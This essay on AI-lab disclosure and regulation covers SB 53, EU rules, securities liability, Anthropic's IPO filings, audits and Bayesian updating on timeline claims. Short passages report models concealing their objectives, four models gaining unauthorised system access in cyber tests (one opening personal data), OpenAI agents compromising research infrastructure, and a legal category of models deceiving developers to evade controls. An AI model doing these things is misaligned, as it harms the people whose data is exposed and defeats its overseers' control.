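Few claims that affect timelines are about catastrophic risk. SB 53 probably doesn't apply to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, Amodei's forecast about code or OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its intern goal. It is more likely to apply to Anthropic's August statement that AI had accelerated its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", because that statement supported a conclusion about risk. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. But the public wording matched Anthropic's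 best guess, so the company would have a strong good-faith defence.

The maximum fine is trivial for a large lab. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to Rijo, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The publicity from a case would probably hurt a lab more than the fine. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, and no penalty appears to have followed.

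Labs also write the frameworks that the law holds them to, so penalties for breaking promises give them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, says that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

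SB 53 gives the state some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). These reports would be especially useful while a lab is withholding its best models, but they go to the state rather than the public.

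The law also protects some whistleblowers. They can go to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe a lab's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. But the strongest protection is for employees whose job is to assess or manage such dangers. The law does little for a researcher who thinks executives are exaggerating the company's progress.

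### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. New York still requires labs to report serious incidents sooner, within 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both laws were bills. Congress could override both laws. According to Mowshowitz, a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic would have replaced a lot of state law.

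The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter comes closer than any other AI rule to requiring companies to give a timeline. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

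These forecasts concern dangerous abilities, not AGI, and the companies define the tiers themselves. The public may see only a summary. But the AI Office can compare what a lab tells it privately with what the lab's leaders say in interviews. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information in response to a request. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was just over $33 billion, would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

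### What a lab risks by misleading investors

US securities law covers many more of a lab's claims, because it applies to any fact a reasonable investor would consider important. Buyers who lose money can sue if the document a company files to sell shares to the public contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, even if nobody meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the price they paid in the offering. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, so a serious misstatement could in principle cost it tens of billions. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they investigated properly, which gave the 22 banks on the prospectus's cover a reason to question Anthropic's claims.

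In 1995 Congress protected listed companies from lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements if the statements come with meaningful warnings, or if the person suing can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic didn't have it for forecasts in its prospectus, although courts may still excuse a forecast surrounded by specific warnings. Now that its shares trade publicly, most of its forecasts can qualify. Many courts read the law as protecting even a forecast that the speaker doesn't believe, if the warnings are good enough.

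The law is closer to requiring candour when a company states an opinion in its prospectus. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that such an opinion can be misleading if the company doesn't hold it, or if the prospectus leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. Suppose a lab wrote in its prospectus, "We expect powerful AI in 2027," when its own forecasting team had put the chance at 20%. Investors who later lost money could argue that the lab should have disclosed the team's estimate.

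Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague optimism, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over Elon Musk's promotion of the cryptocurrency Dogecoin, which he had called the future currency of Earth. The judge found such statements "aspirational and puffery". By the same reasoning, Altman could safely say that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", but a plaintiff could more easily challenge a forecast that gave a date and a probability.

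Fraud law also covers private share sales, so it applies to unlisted companies such as OpenAI. In April 2025 US authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it. Prosecutors said the true rate of automation was effectively zero. They could check Saniger's claim against company records. It would be much harder to prove that a lab leader had lied about when they expected AGI, unless they had given a different date in private messages.

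Employees have more reason to report this kind of lie than the kind SB 53 covers. The SEC pays whistleblowers, whatever their job at the company, 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million.

### What Anthropic told investors

The effect of these rules is easiest to see in a few sentences that Anthropic rewrote twice, about the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, with two later versions.

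| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

This was important news for anyone estimating timelines, but Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed. But someone who read only the system card would have been more reassured. Even the filing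 didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Anthropic also told investors frankly that its models are becoming harder to supervise. It wrote that they had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result", Nolan reported. The company also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One had obtained administrator access and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. These incidents might not have counted as critical under SB 53, because nobody was physically hurt.

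The company was less informative about the chance of disaster. In 94 pages of risk factors, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which could describe a chance of one in a million or one in four. Amodei has been more specific in interviews, where he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Anthropic's emphasis also shifted from danger to its business plan when it addressed investors. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the company warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and urged an industry-wide pause. Mowshowitz reports that in October it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A company could believe both, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

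A company has to tell investors about a danger to the public only if it could also affect the value of the shares, so even a perfectly candid prospectus would leave out a lot that the public needs to know. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

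### Why OpenAI's revenue was both $70 billion and $50 billion

In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October Axios reported that the figure was $20 billion lower. Its sources said the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The Wall Street Journal later put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

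Both figures could be accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose customers pay OpenAI $45 billion a year directly and spend another $25 billion on its models through a cloud company, which passes a fifth of that money to OpenAI. The total is $70 billion if the cloud sales are counted in full, or $50 billion if only OpenAI's share of them is counted.

Accounting rules determine which method a company must use. It can count the full price only if it controls the service before the customer gets it, which an auditor can check by reading the contracts. But those rules don't define annualised revenue. It is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, and companies can choose what to include. A quarterly total is harder to inflate. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion at an annual rate. For a company growing quickly, that fits annualised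 revenue of $50 billion at the end of the quarter much better than $70 billion.

There are no agreed rules for measuring AI research. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had correctly counted 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Readers still couldn't tell which company had automated more of its research, because the two companies count different things. Auditors also don't necessarily check every number in a prospectus. Rijo notes that even Anthropic's third-quarter accounts were unaudited.

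### Letting outsiders in

METR's autumn review of Anthropic covered the pace of research in more depth than any securities filing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the review, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. In return, METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, but they have to trust METR's account of how it bears on the findings.

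An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. When a lab has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows. If a lab commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three harshest, readers would see the other seven and might never learn that the three existed.

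Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab for months with access similar to an employee's. They could see more because they can watch experiments as they happen instead of relying on a report the company wrote afterwards. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept them whether or not its rivals do. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for METR's future work, after an Anthropic announcement that described deeper access. But people who spend months in a lab may come to share its staff's views, and may soften their criticism if they want to be invited back.

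Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under a voluntary White House accord. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. Nothing published so far suggests that the auditors will check forecasts or claims of progress.

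Audits can be much more reliable when the company being audited doesn't choose and pay the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random half of the plants in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants polluted less. AI labs could likewise pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the auditors.

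### Compulsory progress reports

OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would cover the claims that matter most for timelines, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. To be useful, it would have to make every lab report the same things in the same way, for example:

- how often agents succeed on a random sample of real research tasks, grouped by length, with people grading part of the sample
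- how the lab's best internal model scores on a fixed set of tests, compared with its best public model
- how much computing power researchers used for experiments, so that outsiders could separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra chips
- the lab's own probabilities, by date, for a few defined milestones

OpenAI already publishes something like the first of these, so a rule might burden it less than competitors that publish nothing. That is a reason to check the details of its proposal, but not to reject it. Labs probably also have much of the data already. Zinner explains that Anthropic's safety policy includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or models.

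Labs would have to report often. If they reported every quarter and took six weeks to publish, the newest public figures could be four and a half months old. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have more than doubled by then. Labs could report sudden changes within days, as they must with serious incidents.

### Security, secrets and emptier statements

Labs object that detailed reports would help their competitors, including those in other countries, and that every outsider with access is another person who could leak information or be hacked. Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors as a reason for its redactions, and that concern has some merit.

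Letting the inspector see more than the public does would resolve much of this conflict. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator could also publish industry totals, or release a lab's figures after a delay. But a delay long enough to protect secrets might make the figures useless if timelines are short. And if only one or two reviewers see the evidence, the public has to trust them instead of the lab.

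Legal risk could also make labs say less. SB 53 punishes false statements about catastrophic risk but not an executive's silence in an interview, so a cautious lawyer might advise executives to avoid the subject. Outsiders would then lose some of their most revealing evidence, such as Altman's admission that OpenAI had missed goals "miserably". The good-faith exception reduces this risk, but an executive may not want to depend on it in court.

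Compulsory reports would limit this loss, because a company couldn't stay silent about what it had to report. Anthropic's share sale also suggests that liability can make statements more specific. Its account of acceleration became more definite with each filing, when false statements could have cost it more than ever before, but its warning about existential risk stayed vague. Liability seems to do more to sharpen statements about facts and decisions that a company has to keep up to date than statements about probabilities.

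Congress could discourage vague forecasts by protecting a forecast from lawsuits only when the company gives a probability, its reasons and a result that would prove the forecast wrong. A leader who said there was a 40% chance of full research automation by the end of 2028 would then be safer in court than one who said it was coming soon. Some companies would respond by making no forecasts, which is an argument for requiring a few.

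## How far should a lab's statement change a timeline estimate?

No law or audit yet tests whether a lab is likely to meet a long-term goal, so outsiders must judge for themselves how much to believe. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was "making strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anyone who had already estimated the chance that OpenAI would succeed by then had to decide how much to change that estimate.

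The standard method is to compare two probabilities: that the lab would make the statement if the claim is true, and that it would make it if the claim is false. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and the rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate where it was.

### A worked example

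If an automated AI researcher has a 20% chance of existing by March 2028, it arrives on time in 20 of 100 possible futures. Suppose the lab says "we are on track" in 95% of those 20 futures and in 70% of the other 80. It then makes the statement in 19 plus 56, or 75, futures. The researcher arrives on time in 19 of those 75, so the statement raises the estimate from 20% to about 25%.

The table does the same for other news. All the probabilities are invented.

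| News | Probability if the researcher arrives on time | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are on track" | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 25% |
| "We are behind" | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 4% |
| The lab meets a defined milestone on time | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 40% |
| The lab misses that milestone | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 7% |

A lab's statement that it is "on track" barely changes the estimate because outsiders expected to hear it. Before the lab speaks, the possible new estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average to the old estimate of 20%. If there was a 75% chance of hearing "on track", hearing it can't raise the estimate above 20/75, or about 27%, however honest the lab is. A statement that outsiders thought unlikely can change the estimate much more.

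The 70% is the hardest number to choose. It covers both labs that know they are behind and hide it and labs that sincerely think they are on track but run into trouble in 2027. Suppose a perfectly candid lab would still say "on track" in half of the futures where the researcher doesn't arrive. Its statement would raise the estimate only to 32%, because much of the doubt is about the research rather than the lab's honesty.

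### Admissions

Labs that are raising money seldom say they are behind, which is why the admission cuts the estimate so sharply in the example. But a credible admission can still be weak evidence. OpenAI wrote in the same September post that its agents "still require significant human steering". It had no reason to invent this, so we can believe it. Yet agents would probably have needed steering in September 2026 even if a full AI researcher was only 18 months away. If the chance that they would need it was 85% with the researcher on schedule and 97% otherwise, the admission lowers the estimate from 20% to 18%.

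An admission matters more when it concerns something that should already have happened. If OpenAI said in late 2027 that its system had never finished a month-long project, OpenAI would probably miss its March 2028 goal.

Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest also depends on who is listening, so "we are behind" is better evidence in a share prospectus than in a meeting with a regulator. A lab that wants to delay regulation, or to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, may gain by sounding slow. Suppose such a lab would say "we are behind" 40% of the time if the researcher was coming on time and 60% if it wasn't. The estimate then falls only to 14%, not 4%.

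Changes in what a lab usually says are also worth watching. OpenAI gave the March 2028 date in both October 2025 and September 2026. If its next progress report omitted the date, few people would notice, but the omission would probably be more informative than a third claim of "strong progress".

### When several labs agree

If three labs all say they are on track and we treat their statements as independent, we multiply the odds by 1.36 three times, which raises the estimate from 20% to 38%. This is valid only if, once we know whether the claim is true, one lab's statement would not help us predict what the others will say. Labs are far from meeting this condition. Their leaders see the same benchmark results, hire one another's staff and seek the same investors, so if one of them is wrongly optimistic, the others probably are too.

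The labs also all tend to attract people who were already optimistic about AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimated that this biases experts' forecasts by something like decades. That looks too large today, since AI has mostly advanced faster than AI researchers as a group expected, but a smaller bias could still make the labs' errors similar.

A reader can allow for this by estimating how likely each lab is to agree given what the earlier ones have said. Once one lab has said "on track", a second might say the same 98% of the time if the claim is true and 92% if it's false. For a third lab, those figures might be 99% and 97%. Together, the three statements would raise the estimate to 27%, hardly more than the first did alone.

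Several reports sometimes repeat the same statement. OpenAI's research intern goal appeared on the October 2025 livestream, then in The Information, and then in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's co-founder gave his 60% forecast for the end of 2028. Clark's evidence includes OpenAI's goal and a start-up that had raised $500 million to automate AI research. A reader who gives full weight to both the goal and Clark's forecast therefore counts some of the goal twice.

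The bigger risk with Clark's essay is counting data twice, because he says his reasoning comes primarily from public information, and most of the essay lists it. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The best score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code, rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. Clark also relies on METR's time horizons. He includes evidence of AI's remaining limits, such as a test of fine-tuning small models on which the best AI systems scored 25–28% and human researchers scored 51%.

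A forecaster who reached 20% by studying these same results has already used most of the evidence that persuaded Clark. Clark's essay adds his judgment in weighing that evidence and whatever he has learned inside Anthropic. The forecaster should therefore compare how likely Clark would be to write such an essay if the claim were true and if it were false, given the results both have seen. If those chances were 50% and 40%, his forecast would raise the estimate to about 24%. Someone who had never heard of the benchmarks should move further, because they would also be learning about the results from the essay.

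A forecaster can list the data behind an estimate and update only on the parts of a new statement that aren't already on the list. It also helps to check that different statements are about the same event. Clark is forecasting AI that could build its own successor with no human involved, by December 2028. OpenAI's goal is a system that works under human supervision, by March 2028.

### Should outsiders defer to insiders?

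People who argue about this often compare AI firms with carmakers, whom it would seem reasonable to ask how fast cars will be in five years. Critics reply that carmakers would have reason to exaggerate if it brought them subsidies, and that nobody asks tobacco companies whether smoking is safe. The usual answer to the tobacco example is that a company may hide its product's harms and still be the best judge of what the product will be able to do.

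Comparing AI labs to carmakers is more useful than either side suggests, because carmakers have made two quite different kinds of forecast. They could forecast top speeds well, since speed is easy to measure and next year's car resembles this year's, but many forecast self-driving cars very badly. A lab's forecast of next spring's test scores is like a forecast of top speed, while its forecast of when AGI will arrive is more like a 2016 forecast of self-driving cars.

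The case for giving insiders' statements substantial weight rests on their access and recent track record. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says lab leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most right about recent progress. It also grants that they want to hype their work and have been too optimistic. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than lab leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

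Alternatives to insiders' forecasts also have problems. In 2022, published AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. A panel of 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, but they answered before ChatGPT's release and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power.

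Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and came to a similar view. Superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic. AI experts were also too slow. Company leaders were too optimistic, but only a little, and things they expected in six months mostly took six to 18. (Todd also wrote the 80,000 Hours review, so these aren't two independent sources.)

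We can take lab leaders seriously in this way without accepting their dates. If we apply Todd's rule to OpenAI's March 2028 goal, the 18 months that remained in September 2026 become 18 to 54, and the researcher arrives between March 2028 and March 2031. That makes the lab's date the earliest plausible one. But the rule is based on short forecasts and may not work for longer ones.

Jessica Taylor made a well-known case for heavily discounting claims that AGI is near in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She described an organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would bring AGI even sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor argued that people who say AGI is near gain money and influence, that AI had a long history of such promises, and that outsiders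 should expect the same again.

She was right that a secret reason can't persuade anyone who hasn't seen it. But her argument is about motives, and it is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The 20-year forecast in her example, which runs to around 2039, looks much more plausible now than it did to many people in 2019.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders' predictions. They put the labs' private lead at a few months at most, which they considered minor in a three-year forecast. They also noted that Ilya Sutskever had promoted scaling while OpenAI was raising money, then said the age of scaling was over once he ran a start-up that couldn't afford to compete on scale. They did not predict a slowdown themselves, and they were right that it was premature to declare scaling dead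 and that letting models reason for longer would bring rapid short-term gains.

The two camps disagree less than one would think about how far ahead insiders are. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris estimated that a job at a frontier lab would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Lab staff he asked gave similar answers. Employees mostly learn about their own company, and ChatGPT surprised even the people who had built it. But the lead has sometimes been longer. By his account, OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for 10 months.

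Shlegeris runs an AI safety group and hears a lot of gossip from the labs, so an ordinary reader is further behind than he is. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow by about 60% in 2.5 months. Narayanan and colleagues may well be right that this hardly matters over three years, but OpenAI's goal was only 18 months away when it reported strong progress. Shlegeris also expects the lead to grow if AI speeds up one lab's research so much that the lab no longer needs to release its best models. Insiders' views would then deserve more weight, but outsiders would find them harder to check.

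A third approach is to ignore statements and extrapolate from measured trends. Few people do this strictly, but Clark's essay comes close, and 80,000 Hours says it mostly prefers to work from the evidence up. Executives can't inflate a measured trend with their claims, but extrapolating from one can still mislead. Todd's extrapolation to the end of 2026 turned out too slow. The method can also overestimate progress. Clark mentioned a forecast that models might manage 100-hour tasks by the end of this year, but METR's best figure in November was 27 hours.

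People who forecast from trends still have to trust the labs to some extent. Clark's evidence includes Anthropic's own measurements of how much its models can speed up a small training program. The speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. The best data on how often agents finish real research tasks comes from OpenAI.

### Three readings of "strong progress"

OpenAI's September sentence is a fair test of these approaches. Each implies something about how often a lab would write such a sentence if the researcher wasn't going to arrive on time. The numbers are again invented, and the starting point is still 20%.

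| Approach | Probability of the statement if true | If false | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give insiders substantial weight | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Discount them heavily | 98% | 93% | 21% |
| Use only measured trends | Ignored | Ignored | 20% |

Heavy discounting seems about right for this sentence. OpenAI gave no test for "strong progress", and a company that had announced the goal a year earlier was very unlikely to report weak progress. The announcement in the same post that OpenAI had reached its intern goal deserves more weight. It deserves less than the defined milestone in the worked example, because OpenAI published its definition along with the result. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of announcing success with the researcher on course and a 60% chance otherwise, the estimate becomes 27%.

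The figures that came with the announcement are more useful than either sentence, and even someone who ignores lab statements can use them. If OpenAI reports, for example, that agents now finish most three-day tasks without help, the timeline estimate should change under all three approaches. The approaches differ by only 12 points on "strong progress", so whether to trust insiders matters less here than whether the labs publish anything that would look different if they were failing.

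Dismissing a statement as worthless means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 20%. Hearing "on track" should lower the estimate only if labs say it *more* often when they are failing. That is possible, since a company short of money may promote its progress more, but it needs a separate argument.

### Dismissing a true warning

Sceptics of the labs have made this mistake with warnings. After Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, found no evidence yet that the model had significantly changed the risks to computer security. He relied on early tests by independent researchers, which are a good reason for doubt. Two months later Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treated the model's wider release as a sign that the warning had been overblown,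 and noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped since the warning. But Anthropic had added guardrails before the wider release. A company would do that whether the original danger was real or hype, so the release is weak evidence for either.

Two events that summer make it hard to maintain that the general warning about dangerous AI hacking was just marketing. On 20 July OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" hacking abilities. Both cases involved OpenAI's models, so they don't prove that Anthropic was right about Mythos.

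Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, classed even Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Jones fairly complained that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity. But the argument that warnings are self-interested is weakest when the person giving the warning has just quit the job. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The survey is much more independent of the labs than another executive's interview, but it concerns how dangerous AI will be and provides little evidence about dates.

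In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for the grant-maker once called Open Philanthropy, describes making the same kind of error. At a 2015 conference, he decided that fears about advanced AI were a distraction from helping the poor. He had reasoned that if AI were going to be so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions are poor at prediction. If so, they would have been quiet whether or not AI was about to take off, and their silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

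Matthews's change of mind also counts for somewhat less as evidence, because it's easy to remember the one group of futurists who were right. He mentions an earlier group, the Extropians, whose record was much worse.

How much harm an error does depends on how people use the estimate. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on precautions that would prevent $10 billion of damage if an automated AI researcher arrived by March 2028. The precautions are worth buying at any probability above 10%. The decision is the same at 20%, 25% or 32%, so a lab that exaggerated its progress wouldn't change it. But a lab that falsely said it was behind, and was believed, could lower the estimate to 4% and persuade the government to do nothing.
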